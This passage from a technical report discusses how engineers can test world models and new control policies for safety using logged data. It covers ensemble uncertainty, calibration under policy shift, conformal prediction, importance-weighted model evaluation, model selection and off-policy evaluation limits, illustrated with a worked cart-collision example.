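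This does not happen with every model. In two other model families, Vakalis found correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 for disagreement across a similar range of situations and actions, compared with 0.521 and 0.140 for distance from the training data. Weighting distance and disagreement equally improved the ranking in the first family, but in these two it was slightly worse than using disagreement alone. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a detector tuned on one model will work on another.

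*Perturb and Correct* (2026) tested an ensemble made by altering a single trained model, which takes less compute than training several. It trained the models on expert behavior in simulated robots, then tested whether their uncertainty distinguished that behavior from random actions. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen step from the new behavior gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar step. It was at least 0.98 for three of the robots but 0.343 for a humanoid, which is worse than guessing. Random actions are also easier to detect than those of an optimized policy, which may differ from the old ones in only a few important places.

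Khan and Šiljak measured errors in physical units, using the block-pushing task Push-T and an ensemble of three models. One step ahead in familiar conditions, the models' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error in the block's position. By step 15 of an imagined run, the correlation had fallen to 0.22. Unfamiliar action sequences raised the error 2.6-fold by step 10 but disagreement only 1.2-fold. Unlike Berger and colleagues, Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement kept growing over 50 steps. But the step number alone ranked the errors just as well, so the growth did little to identify the runs that had gone wrong.

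Khan and Šiljak's most striking result came from making the floor slippery. The physical error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement among the models fell to 0.77 times. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. In the training data the block moved only while the robot was pushing it, so training did little to make the models use the block's motion in earlier frames. Removing that motion from their input changed the one-step error by a few percent at most. Nothing therefore made their predictions disagree when the block kept sliding, and Khan and Šiljak doubt that a more varied ensemble would help. This test changed the environment rather than the policy, but a new policy can likewise reach situations where something that was redundant in the old data starts to matter.

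The ensemble was small and trained only briefly, and the study covers a single task. However, a fully trained model that other researchers had released also ignored the block's motion.

### Learned confidence in video models

Ensembles of large video models need a lot of compute, so some developers train one model to estimate its own errors. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network to a model that predicts video from a robot's actions. For each small part of the predicted video, the network estimates the probability that the error is below a chosen threshold. The training uses proper scoring rules, which give the best average score for reporting the true probabilities. The aim is calibration, meaning that about 80% of the parts given 80% confidence should have errors below the threshold.

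For the out-of-distribution tests, Mei and colleagues recorded 50 runs of a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, ten for each of five changes: new background objects, different lighting, more clutter, new or rearranged target objects, and a gripper disguised with light items such as a towel. They then gave the model the robot's actions and compared the videos it generated with the recordings. They report that calibration was only slightly worse than under normal conditions, and that the confidence maps highlighted invented or distorted objects.

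The paper reports an average calibration error of 0.0998 and a maximum of 0.171 alongside these tests, but its wording leaves it unclear whether the figures refer to the altered scenes or to normal conditions. An average error of 0.0998 means that stated confidence and actual accuracy differ by about ten percentage points. On the ordinary test data, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.373 for a version with a fixed error threshold and −0.172 for a more flexible one, and on a second, more varied dataset it was −0.149. Higher confidence therefore went with lower error, as it should, but only weakly. An approximate ensemble, which used the variation between repeated videos from one model, did about as well (0.42, against −0.36 for the new method in the same comparison).

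These tests provide little evidence about a change of policy. All five changes were to the scene, and the disguised gripper was meant to leave the robot's dynamics much the same. No test ran a new policy in a familiar kitchen. Mei and colleagues also state that their theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution.

A certificate about collisions depends on the odds of an event, and confidence in individual parts of a video also doesn't establish that those odds are right. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) had six video models generate scenes with known odds, such as dice rolls, 32 times each. Most combinations of model and scene had significantly wrong odds, and one model always rolled the same number.

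Oefinger and colleagues propose that a world model used for testing should come with a stated range of conditions and give no results outside it. They add that no method yet defines that range and detects departures from it reliably across different kinds of robot.

### Why calibration does not carry over

A model's calibration depends on the distribution of situations it is tested on. Suppose another model of the cart predicts a 0.03% collision risk for every step, whatever the speed. That is the old controller's actual average, so the model is perfectly calibrated on the old controller's steps. Under the new policy, 1.8% of steps end in a collision, about 60 times the predicted rate. The model's errors on fast and slow steps cancel out only when those steps occur in the same proportions as under the old controller.

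An alarm threshold set on old data has a similar limitation. Seo and colleagues chose theirs so that most familiar runs would pass, with a guarantee on how many would, but not on how many unfamiliar steps the alarm would miss. When they loosened the threshold slightly, their best monitor caught 43% of unsafe states instead of 95%. They also warn that a prediction can be wrong even when the step is familiar and the alarm correctly doesn't flag it.

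Their threshold came from conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to build prediction sets that contain the real outcome at a guaranteed rate. Engineers compute an error score for each of n held-out steps and find, for example, the 90th percentile, with a small correction for the sample size. The prediction set for a new step contains every outcome whose score would be no higher than that percentile. If the new step comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the set contains the real outcome at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is. Changing the policy breaks this condition. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) updates a controller in rounds, so it has to add a margin to each threshold before using it for the next policy.

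Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee by weighting the held-out steps. If w(x) is the coverage ratio at x, held-out step i gets the weight

w(x_i) / ( Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x) ),

where x is the new step. The remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to an infinite score, in case the new step is worse than anything in the held-out data. The method assumes that only the frequency of situations changes, and that what follows from each situation stays the same. This suits a change of policy in an unchanged environment, as long as the recorded state is complete.

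The test used 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with the mix of test cases shifted artificially. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value only 82.2% of the time. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by a classifier.

In that experiment the shift was moderate and there were only five features. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee is exact when the ratio is known. The method also requires the old data to cover every situation that can arise in the new data. With estimated weights, the success rate can miss its target by an amount that depends on the estimation error, as *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) shows for predictions about a new policy's returns. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the difficulty of evaluating such ratios has limited practical use, particularly in high dimensions.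 If the old controller recorded the probabilities of its actions, engineers know the action part of the ratio exactly but still have to estimate the state part.

Knowing the exact ratios does not solve the cart's problem. With all 10,000 logged steps as held-out data, a new fast step has a weight of 90 out of a total of 10,090, so 0.9% of the weight goes to the infinite score. The prediction set must therefore include every possible outcome if the engineers ask for a success rate above 99.1%. If they ask for 95%, a set containing only "no collision" meets the target, because 98% of fast steps end without one. The guarantee is also an average over all the logs the old controller might have produced, including the 13% that contain no fast collision. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies guarantees for the particular dataset that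 engineers have. In one of its examples, the largest ratio is 21, and bounds that scale with this ratio effectively shrink the dataset by a factor of 21. For the cart, the same scaling would reduce 10,000 logged steps to about 111.

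## Reweighting logged data to test the model

The cart's log has about 100 fast steps, which count for 1% of an ordinary accuracy score, although the new policy drives fast 90% of the time. Engineers can correct this by weighting the logged steps to match the mix of situations the new policy would produce, then measuring the model's errors on the weighted log. This method, called off-policy model evaluation, needs no new trials, only logged steps that the engineers kept out of the model's training.

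### The weighted error

Let ℓ(s, a, s′) be any measure of how badly the model predicted the step from state s, with action a, to state s′. The engineers want the average of ℓ over the target policy's steps, whose frequencies are d_π, but the frequencies in the log are μ. Multiplying and dividing by μ gives

To estimate a world model's expected loss under the policy π being verified, we can average its loss ℓ on logged transitions, weighting each by w(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a). Here d_π and μ are the state-action distributions of π and of the logged data. The environment's transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) are the same under both, so Σ d_π(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a) · ℓ = Σ μ(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a) · w(s, a) · ℓ, provided μ(s, a) > 0 for every state-action pair that π reaches.

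The right-hand side is an average over logged steps, so (1/N) · Σ_i w_i · ℓ_i estimates it from N logged steps. The importance weight w_i is the coverage ratio for step i. The real dynamics P do not appear in the weight because the same environment responds to both policies. Where μ is zero, there are no steps to weight, so the estimate leaves out whatever the policy does there.

The choice of ℓ needs some care. Total variation distance compares two whole distributions, while the log holds only one next state per step. Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, start instead from the difference between a policy's value in the model and in reality. For the probability of a violation in runs of n steps, their result becomes

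model's violation probability − real one = n · E[ w(s, a) · ( E_s̃[û(s̃)] − û(s′) ) ].

The outer average is over logged steps, s̃ is a next state drawn from the model, and û(s) is the probability, in the model, that a run continuing from s ends in a violation. The state must include the number of steps left. This is the version of the simulation lemma that averages over real visits, without the absolute values. Its drawback was that engineers can compute û by simulation but do not know the real visits, and the weights let them estimate the average over those visits from the logged steps.

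Errors in opposite directions cancel in this formula. This cancellation is correct for one policy and one specification, but a result near zero does not show that the model is accurate at each step.

### Why the weights must cover states as well as actions

The action ratio is usually the easier part of the weight to compute, but it doesn't account for how often each policy reaches a state. Suppose the old controller took a loading ramp once in every 100 times it reached a junction, and the new policy always takes it. Both policies brake on the ramp. The action ratio is 100 at the junction but 1 on the ramp, so weighting by it alone leaves the ramp steps with the small share they had in the log, although the new policy spends 100 times as much time there. If the model is wrong about braking on the ramp, action ratios alone understate the effect of that error by a factor of 100.

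Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, trace the habit to problems with a single decision, such as choosing a patient's treatment. There the policy has no influence on which states occur, and the action ratio is the correct weight. Over several steps, earlier actions change the later states, so the weight must include the state ratio. Multiplying the action ratios of all the steps so far would also account for this, but Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, notes that such products can grow exponentially with the length of the run. (Evaluators mostly use them to estimate a policy's results without a model.)

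Apart from the runs that collisions cut short, the cart's state ratio is 1, so its action ratios are enough.

### Estimating the weights

The classifier from the search for gaps estimates the ratio for visits in the model, but the formula above needs the real ones. Another group of methods finds them from the log alone, using the fact that every visit to a place is either the start of a run or follows from an earlier visit. For runs with a discount factor γ, the correct weights satisfy

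E[ w(s, a) · ( f(s, a) − γ · f(s′, a′) ) ] = (1−γ) · E_start[ f ]

for every test function f. The first average is over the log, a′ is an action that the target policy would choose in the logged next state s′, and E_start is the average over the policy's first steps. If f is 1 on the ramp and 0 elsewhere, the equation says that the weighted visits to the ramp must equal the starts there plus the discounted weighted steps that lead onto it. Nothing in it depends on the world model.

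*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) introduced an early method of this kind. The method looks for weights that minimize the largest violation of the balance over a chosen class of test functions. In 2021, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup still wrote in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling* that the leading methods relied on complex optimization tricks and succeeded mostly on toy problems.

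*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) presents a more recent method that needs no class of test functions. The method starts from a guess, such as equal weights, moves the weighted log one step forward under the target policy, fits new weights to the result and repeats. In the exact version, each round multiplies the distance from the true weights (measured as relative entropy) by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, the distance is guaranteed to halve only every 69 rounds. The practical version fits the weights with ordinary tools such as neural networks, and mainly requires that the fitted functions can represent the true weights.

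No method can recover the weights if the policy takes steps that the log does not cover. In that case, van der Laan and Kallus count only the visits before the first such step. The share of visits they keep shows how much of the policy's behavior the log can test. If the cart's log had no fast steps, 90% of the new policy's runs would leave the log's coverage at the first step.

### What the weighted log shows about the cart

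Suppose all 10,000 logged steps are available for validation. With the coverage ratios of 90 and about 0.1 as weights, the effective sample size is

(Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i² = 10,000² / 810,101 ≈ 123.

For estimating an average under the new policy, the log is therefore worth about as much as 123 steps recorded under that policy.

Each fast collision in the log adds 0.9 percentage points (90/10,000) to the weighted collision rate, while each slow collision adds about 0.001 points. The true rate under the new policy is 1.8% per step, but the model predicts 0.01%.

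| Fast collisions in the log | Probability of such a log | Weighted collision rate per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13% | about 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 27% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 18% | 2.7% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 3.6% or more |

In most of these cases, reweighting reveals that the model is wrong. If the model were right, 100 fast steps would include a collision only 1% of the time, so even one collision is strong evidence against it.

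In the remaining 13% of cases, the weighted log shows no error, and the usual warning signs are missing too. The effective sample size is still 123 because it depends only on the weights, and a standard error computed from the weighted steps is close to zero because the steps all give the same result.

The 3% upper limit on the fast risk is a better guide. It solves (1−p)^100 = 0.05, so at that risk 100 fast steps would pass without a collision only 5% of the time. If the fast risk were 3%, the new policy's average risk per step would be about 2.7%, and 1−0.973^20, or about 42%, of its runs would end in a collision. The requirement is less than 1%, so 100 fast steps without a collision don't show whether the policy meets it.

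The weighted log can justify rejecting the cart's model but not approving it, because one fast collision changes the estimate by at least 0.009, more than 20 times the tolerance of 0.0004.

### Prediction distance and the double-sampling problem

Engineers often have several candidate models, such as simulators with different friction settings or networks of different sizes, and want to use the log to pick one. A natural way to score each candidate is to sample a next state from it and measure the distance to the logged next state. In a random environment, the wrong model can get the best score even with unlimited data.

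A correct model of a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, also flips a fair coin. Its prediction matches the real flip half the time and is off by 1 otherwise, so its average squared error is 1/2. A wrong model that always predicts 0.5, a value the coin never produces, is off by 0.5 every time, so its average squared error is only 1/4. Jiang builds a small decision problem in which the two models' reward predictions have these same errors. In that problem, the wrong model also gives the best policy a value of 1/2 when its real value is 1.

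The correct model loses because its own randomness counts against it, and the correction from Voelcker and colleagues works here too. Likelihood avoids the problem, but *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that most complex simulators can generate next states but can't compute their probabilities.

The problem is more serious when the score concerns the consequences a model predicts. Each candidate model implies a value for every state and action, which for a certificate is the predicted probability of a violation. If the candidate is right, this prediction may rise or fall from one step to the next, but its average change is zero. It seems reasonable to square the changes along the logged runs, add them up, and choose the candidate with the smallest total.

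Suppose the coin decides whether a run ends in a violation, with heads meaning that it does. The correct candidate predicts 1/2 before the flip, then 1 after heads or 0 after tails, a squared change of 1/4. Another candidate predicts 1/2 before the flip, then 3/4 after heads or 1/4 after tails. Its squared change is 1/16 at the flip and another 1/16 when the outcome arrives. The total of 1/8 is lower than 1/4, so the wrong candidate scores better because it changes its prediction too little after the flip, even when a violation has become certain.

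This time the unwanted variance comes from the real environment, and its size depends on the candidate. If a log contained two independent next states for the same state and action, engineers could multiply the two changes instead of squaring one, and the noise would average out. Logs almost never contain such a pair, and researchers call this the double-sampling problem.

### Selectors that avoid the problem

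Liu and colleagues propose three ways around it. They work with discounted rewards, where candidate i implies a value Q_i(s, a), the total future reward it predicts. On a logged step with reward r, the candidate's inconsistency is

e_i = Q_i(s, a) − r − γ · Q_i(s′, π),

where the last term averages over the actions that the target policy would choose in s′.

The regression-based selector estimates the noise-free part of e_i by simulating one step in each candidate model j and the rest of the run in model i. It keeps the estimate that best fits the logged steps, and candidate i's score is the average squared difference between that estimate and Q_i. If the true model is among the candidates, one of the estimates is the correct one. The sign-flip selector uses the same simulations to estimate whether Q_i is too high or too low at each step, so that it can add up absolute errors instead of squared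 ones.

LSTD-Tournament needs only the values. It multiplies each candidate's inconsistency by the values of every candidate k in turn and scores candidate i by

max_k | (1/N) · Σ Q_k(s, a) · e_i |.

Because e_i enters without a square, the noise averages out. For the correct candidate, every one of these averages tends to zero.

The guarantees assume that the correct model or value function is among the candidates. They also depend on coverage. For the regression-based selector, the error in the chosen model's estimate of the policy's value is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most

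V_max / (1−γ) · √( 152 · C · ln(4m/δ) / N ),

where m is the number of candidates, V_max is the largest possible value and C is the average coverage ratio over the target policy's own steps. The cart's C is 81. With five candidates, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the square root alone is about 2.7, which says nothing about a probability.

Liu and colleagues tested the selectors on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 3,200 logged steps per test. They made 15 candidate simulators by varying gravity from roughly normal to five times normal, and another 15 by varying the random noise. They used some of these as the real environment. Prediction distance did badly when the real environment was noisy, as expected from the theory, while LSTD-Tournament was reliable throughout. In a smaller comparison with five candidates, the two selectors that run extra simulations largely avoided the failures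 of prediction distance. LSTD-Tournament was generally more robust than both even though it uses less information, which surprised the researchers.

They also replaced part of the log with data from a policy that behaved very differently from the target. Most selectors got worse as the share of relevant data shrank. When they left the true simulator out of the candidates, errors rose for all methods as the remaining candidates became less like it.

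### Bellman tournaments

Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus extended the idea in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (October 2026). They observe that the ideal function to multiply by e_i is the candidate's own error, Q_i minus the true value. The true value is unknown, but if candidate j is close to it, Q_i − Q_j is close to the ideal function. Their method, pairwise Bellman validation, tries all the differences, subtracts a penalty that keeps very poor candidates from distorting the result, and takes the worst result. The guarantee holds even when no candidate is correct or when several are nearly identical, a case that weakens LSTD-Tournament's guarantee.

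The method's main condition is that a candidate's error must show up clearly in the average over the log. This always holds if the target policy produced the data, but can fail if another policy did. A simple sufficient condition, which the researchers call overly strong, is γ²C < 1. Here C is the largest factor by which one step under the target policy raises the frequency of any state-action pair above its frequency in the log. At γ = 0.99, C must be below about 1.02, which allows almost no shift. A second version of the method removes the condition by applying importance weights, but these have to be estimated.

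The table gives the average error in the policy's estimated value after selection. DeepOPE is a set of 220 tests on four simulated robots. Its errors are fractions of the range between the best and worst policy values, and its candidates are value functions rather than simulators, fitted directly to data.

| Selector | Hopper, main tests | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
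| Squared inconsistency | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |
| LSTD-Tournament (unnormalized) | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Pairwise validation, unweighted | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| Pairwise validation, weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |

Avoiding the double-sampling problem clearly helps, but weighting did not help in these tests. In a separate experiment, where about one in ten logged runs followed the target policy, the weighted version had a lower overall error than the others at every sample size. Importance weights may therefore be most useful when the log already contains a fair amount of the target policy's behavior.

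Precautions against unstable weights can discard or distort correct ones. Van der Laan and colleagues discarded estimated weights whose effective sample size was below 5% of the data. The cart's weights are exactly right, but this rule would discard them because their effective sample size is 1.2% of the data. They also flattened the weights they kept, by taking the fifth root and rescaling. Flattening the cart's weights would raise the effective sample size from 123 to about 9,300, but it would reduce the fast steps' share of the total weight from 90% to 4%. The result would be a precise estimate for a policy that seldom goes fast. Flattening may still be worthwhile for ranking models, where stability matters more than the exact mix of steps, but engineers should not compare an error computed with flattened weights to the certificate's tolerance.

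### Training a model for many policies

The weights can also be used to train the model. *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning* (2022) multiplies each step's log-likelihood by its importance weight for the current policy. A variant that measured model error by its effect on estimated value did worse on almost every dataset, possibly because the value estimates were inaccurate.

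Weighted training makes a difference only if the model can't fit all the data at once. Voloshin and colleagues prove that when a model can store a separate probability for every transition, and the data contain every state-action pair, their weighted method gives the same answer as ordinary counting. A cart model with a separate risk for each speed would estimate the fast risk as the share of fast steps that ended in a collision, whatever the weights. In a model with a single risk for both speeds, weighting would move the estimate from 0.03% to 1.8% on average. Weighting changes which steps such a model gets right, but it adds no information about fast driving.

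An organization may want one model for policies that do not exist yet, so it cannot compute their weights. Minimax model learning, the method of Voloshin and colleagues, considers a whole class of possible weights w and a class of possible value functions V. It chooses the model whose largest error

| E[ w(s, a) · ( E_s̃[V(s̃)] − V(s′) ) ] |

over both classes is smallest. If the classes contain the right pair for the policy in question, this worst case limits the error in the policy's value. Engineers can check part of that condition by simulation, but the part that involves the real environment remains an assumption.

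In tests on a simulated cart balancing a pole, the method estimated a policy's value with almost ten times less error than maximum likelihood. But widening the class of weights makes the model worse for any single policy. A model that is good for evaluation can also be bad for planning. In a simple control problem with random noise, the method picked a model that evaluated the given policy better than the usual choice did, but a policy optimized in that model would have been suboptimal in reality.

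Chen and colleagues let an adversary choose the weights. In principle, the adversary finds the policy under which the current model is most wrong, and the model then trains on the log reweighted to resemble data from that policy. Nobody can collect data from the worst policy, so their algorithm, GALILEO, approximates it with two classifiers. One learns to tell real transitions from the model's, and the other does the same without seeing the next state. Comparing their outputs distinguishes wrong predictions from unusual situations, and GALILEO gives more weight to steps with wrong predictions.

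On a food-delivery platform, human experts had paid couriers larger allowances when few couriers were available. A conventionally trained model learned from this data that larger allowances reduce the supply of couriers, so a policy optimized in it would have canceled the allowances. A model trained with GALILEO learned correctly that larger allowances increase the supply, and in trials in six cities a policy planned with it raised the supply by 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points. This kind of correction works only if the log records what the experts were reacting to.

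On simulated robots, GALILEO had a slightly higher error than conventional training on the training data, but a lower and more stable one on data from other policies. Its estimates for ten unseen policies had a normalized error of 0.37, compared with 0.48 for the next best method. But errors built up so much over the standard 1,000 steps that no model produced a reasonable policy, and for one of the three robots, none did even over 10 to 40 steps. The training also depends on several approximations. Its formal objective assumes that the old policy had some chance of taking every action in every state, and reweighting the log cannot reveal errors in situations the log does not contain.

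### From the best candidate to an acceptable one

A selector only ranks the candidates it receives, so the best of them may still be far too inaccurate. On DeepOPE, even the best method in the table left an average error of almost 60% of the range between the best and worst policies. Suppose the cart's engineers compare three models with fast risks of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005, and the log contains two fast collisions. A good selector will choose 0.0005, which is still 40 times too low. The engineers therefore need to test separately whether an upper confidence limit on the chosen model's weighted error is within the tolerance.

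That test needs data that wasn't used to fit the models. Liu and colleagues and van der Laan and colleagues both require this separation for their guarantees. The final test also needs different steps from those used to select the model, because the model that wins a comparison has usually benefited from some luck on the data used to make it.

The policy can also carry information from the log, which is easier to overlook. If a log contains 50 attempts at each of 20 maneuvers, and every attempt has a 2% risk of collision, about seven maneuvers will show no collisions by chance. A policy optimized in a model trained on this log will favor those seven. Checking it against the same attempts will always show zero collisions, but 50 new attempts at any one of those maneuvers would have a 64% chance of including at least one. Engineers should therefore set the validation data aside before anyone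 trains the model or the policy. They should also split the log by whole runs, since neighboring steps are too similar to count as independent.

When the relevant steps are rare, setting data aside can leave too few to rule out a high risk. If the cart's engineers reserve half of their log for validation, they have about 50 fast steps to test with. Even if none of these ends in a collision, the upper limit on the fast risk rises from 3% to 6%. A 6% risk would mean collisions in about two thirds of runs.

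## Testing the new policy's safety directly from logs

Engineers can also use the logs, without the world model, to estimate how often the new policy would violate the specification in reality. This is off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a target policy would perform from data that another policy produced. Most of its methods estimate rewards, but they also work for violations if the reward is set to 1 on the step where a violation occurs and 0 on every other step.

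Engineers can then compare the estimate with the model's prediction. If the model predicts collisions in 0.2% of the cart's runs and the logs give a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 50%, then either the model is wrong about this policy or the estimate rests on a false assumption. Once the engineers have ruled out a false assumption, the certificate is no evidence that the policy is safe. Agreement is less conclusive, because a model can predict the right collision rate for this policy and still be wrong about others. A cart model with a collision risk of 1.8% per step at both speeds would predict the new policy's 30% almost exactly, but it would also predict 30% for a policy that always drives slowly and actually collides in 0.2% of runs.

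### Weighting whole runs

Importance sampling gives each logged run a weight, which is the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. With m logged runs, the estimated violation rate is

(1/m) · Σ_i ρ_i · Z_i, where ρ_i = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t),

and Z_i is 1 if run i contains a violation and 0 otherwise. As with the weights used to test the model, the environment's own probabilities cancel out. If the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one takes, the estimate is unbiased, which means that it would be right on average over many logs.

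The per-decision version weights each cost c_t only by the actions up to that step:

(1/m) · Σ_i Σ_t ρ_{1:t} · c_t.

Later actions cannot change an earlier cost, so leaving out their ratios removes noise. The two versions give the same result for the cart because a collision ends the run.

Their main weakness is the variance from multiplying so many ratios. The cart's mean squared weight is about 81 for one step and 81^20, or about 10^38, for a run of 20 steps. A typical run under the new policy has 18 fast steps. The old controller would produce a run with at least that many about once in 5 × 10^33 attempts, and the log holds only about 500 runs.

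The estimate therefore depends on chance details of the log. Suppose the log contains one fast collision, preceded only by slow steps. If the collision happened on the first step of a run, the estimated collision rate is 18%. If it happened on the second step, the estimate is 1.8%, and on the tenth it is about one in five billion. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. It usually reduces the variance but adds some bias. With a collision on the tenth step, however, it would estimate the cart's collision rate at close to 100%, because that one short run has more weight than all the others combined.

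Whole-run weights work better when the policies are similar. The table shows the effective sample size of the 500 runs for new policies that differ in how often they go fast. The calculation ignores the few runs that collisions cut short.

| New policy's share of fast steps | Mean squared weight of a run | Equivalent number of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.2 | 409 |
| 5% | 20 | 25 |
| 10% | 156,000 | less than 1 |
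| 90% | 10^38 | practically 0 |

This happens because the method assumes very little. It treats every history as a separate situation, so it cannot use the fact that a fast step is equally risky at the start and the end of a run. If the recorded state is complete, engineers can weight state-action pairs instead, as in the test of the model, and the log is still worth about 123 steps. If the state omits something, such as a wet floor, those weights can give wrong results, but whole-run weights stay correct as long as the old controller's choices depended only on what the log records.

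### Working backward from the end of a run

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the products of weights by estimating a risk for each state and action. It begins at the last step and moves backward, fitting

q̂_t = argmin over q in F of (1/m) · Σ_i [ q(s_t, a_t) − c_t − q̂_{t+1}(s_{t+1}, π) ]².

Here F is the class of functions the engineers allow, such as a type of neural network. The last term is the estimated risk from the next state onward under the new policy, and it is zero after a violation or the final step. The estimated violation rate is the average of q̂_1 over the starting states, with actions chosen by the new policy.

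The result depends on F. For the cart, suppose the log contains two fast collisions and one slow one. If F allows a separate risk for each speed and treats all 20 steps alike, the method gives about 30%. If F ignores speed, the method gives 0.6%, the old controller's collision rate. The world model has the same blind spot, so the two estimates could agree closely and both be far from the truth. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) object to regression methods in general because the bias from a poor choice of functions is hard to measure from data.

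Even if the class F contains the correct answer, that may not be enough. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) gives the usual sufficient condition, Bellman completeness. It requires that one exact backward step from any function in F give another function in F, which keeps approximation errors from multiplying along the run. Adding functions to F can break the condition, because their backward steps must be in F too. The method also has its own settings, such as the network's size and learning rate, and Liu and colleagues ask who should tune them. In preliminary tests, they found that the evaluation method often diverged for policies from one popular training method.

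### Combining weights with predictions

The doubly robust estimator starts from a predicted risk and uses weighted data to correct it. For violations, Jiang and Li's formula is

V_t = v̂(s_t) + ρ_t · ( c_t + V_{t+1} − q̂(s_t, a_t) ),

where ρ_t is the action ratio for that step and v̂(s) is the average of q̂(s, a) over the new policy's actions. The calculation runs backward through each logged run, and the average of V_1 over all runs is the estimate.

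The predictions can come from the world model that is under test. Writing out the formula then gives

V_1 = v̂(s_1) + Σ_t ρ_{1:t} · ( c_t + v̂(s_{t+1}) − q̂(s_t, a_t) ).

The first term is the model's prediction for the policy. The sum, averaged over the logged runs, estimates the error in that prediction. If the weights are correct, the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the model is.

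If a human produced the log, engineers have to estimate the action probabilities. Bannon, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Causality and Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use the case of a single decision to explain why the estimator is called doubly robust. In that case, the bias is the average product of the error in the action probabilities and the error in the predicted outcomes, so it is zero if either the probabilities or the predictions are correct. If both are wrong, the estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate.

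Jiang and Li tested the estimator on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. It was more accurate than importance sampling for all four target policies, though they had mixed the old policy into three of the four to make them more similar to it. On a sailing task, weighted importance sampling did as well as the estimator in two of four cases.

Good predictions remove the noise that comes from the old policy's random choices, but not the noise from the environment. Jiang and Li prove a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator that treats every history as a separate state:

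Σ_t E[ ρ_{1:t−1}² · Var(V(s_t)) ],

where V is the true value under the new policy, and the variance is over the environment's choice of the next state. The doubly robust estimator reaches this limit when its predictions are perfect. The cart's collisions come from the environment, so even perfect predictions would lower the variance by only about 2%, leaving it near 2 × 10^36 per run.

In *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021) trained world models on logs from nine simulated control tasks and estimated each policy's value by running it in the model. Their best type of model gave more accurate estimates than the methods that did not use a model. When the two kinds of estimate differ, the log-based one is therefore not necessarily more accurate. Its advantage is that its errors can have different causes, provided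 it does not share the model's assumptions.

### Limits that apply to every estimator

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple argument for why coverage matters. Suppose two environments are identical except in one state, which gives a reward of +1 in one and −1 in the other. The new policy visits this state often, but only a fraction μ of the logged steps come from it. No calculation can tell the environments apart until the log contains a step from that state, which takes about 1/μ samples on average.

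Good coverage is enough when there are few states, but when there are many, the estimator has to generalize between them, and much stronger limits apply. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, study a case that looks favorable, where every policy's value is a weighted sum of d known features and the data cover all the features as evenly as possible. Ordinary regression would work for a single step, but they prove that for H steps any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with 90% probability. With 10 features and 20 steps, that is about 10^14 samples. The errors can grow geometrically as the estimator works backward through the steps, even with only two actions and a modest number of states.

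Logs may be insufficient even when they cover the states and actions themselves, and not just their features. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021) constructs a three-step problem in which the coverage ratio is at most 16 and the number of samples must still grow with the cube root of the number of states. If the states are camera images, the required number of samples is astronomical. Jia and colleagues prove that when the logs contain complete runs, the data requirement can still grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if a single policy produced all the runs and the coverage ratio grows only with the cube of the length. Their hard cases contain states that have the same value but lead to different places, and the estimator cannot tell them apart.

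More data may not help at all. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) describes a case in which every algorithm has a constant error even with infinite data. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives an example in which the smallest achievable error grows without limit as two relevant states become harder to distinguish from the log. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses such results to justify assuming Bellman completeness, since little is possible when the function class merely contains the right function.

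Tkachuk and colleagues show that other strong assumptions can also be enough. They assume complete runs, known action probabilities, values that are linear in known features for every policy, and a log that covers whatever any policy might do. The number of runs they need then grows as

C^5 · H^7 · d^3 / ε²,

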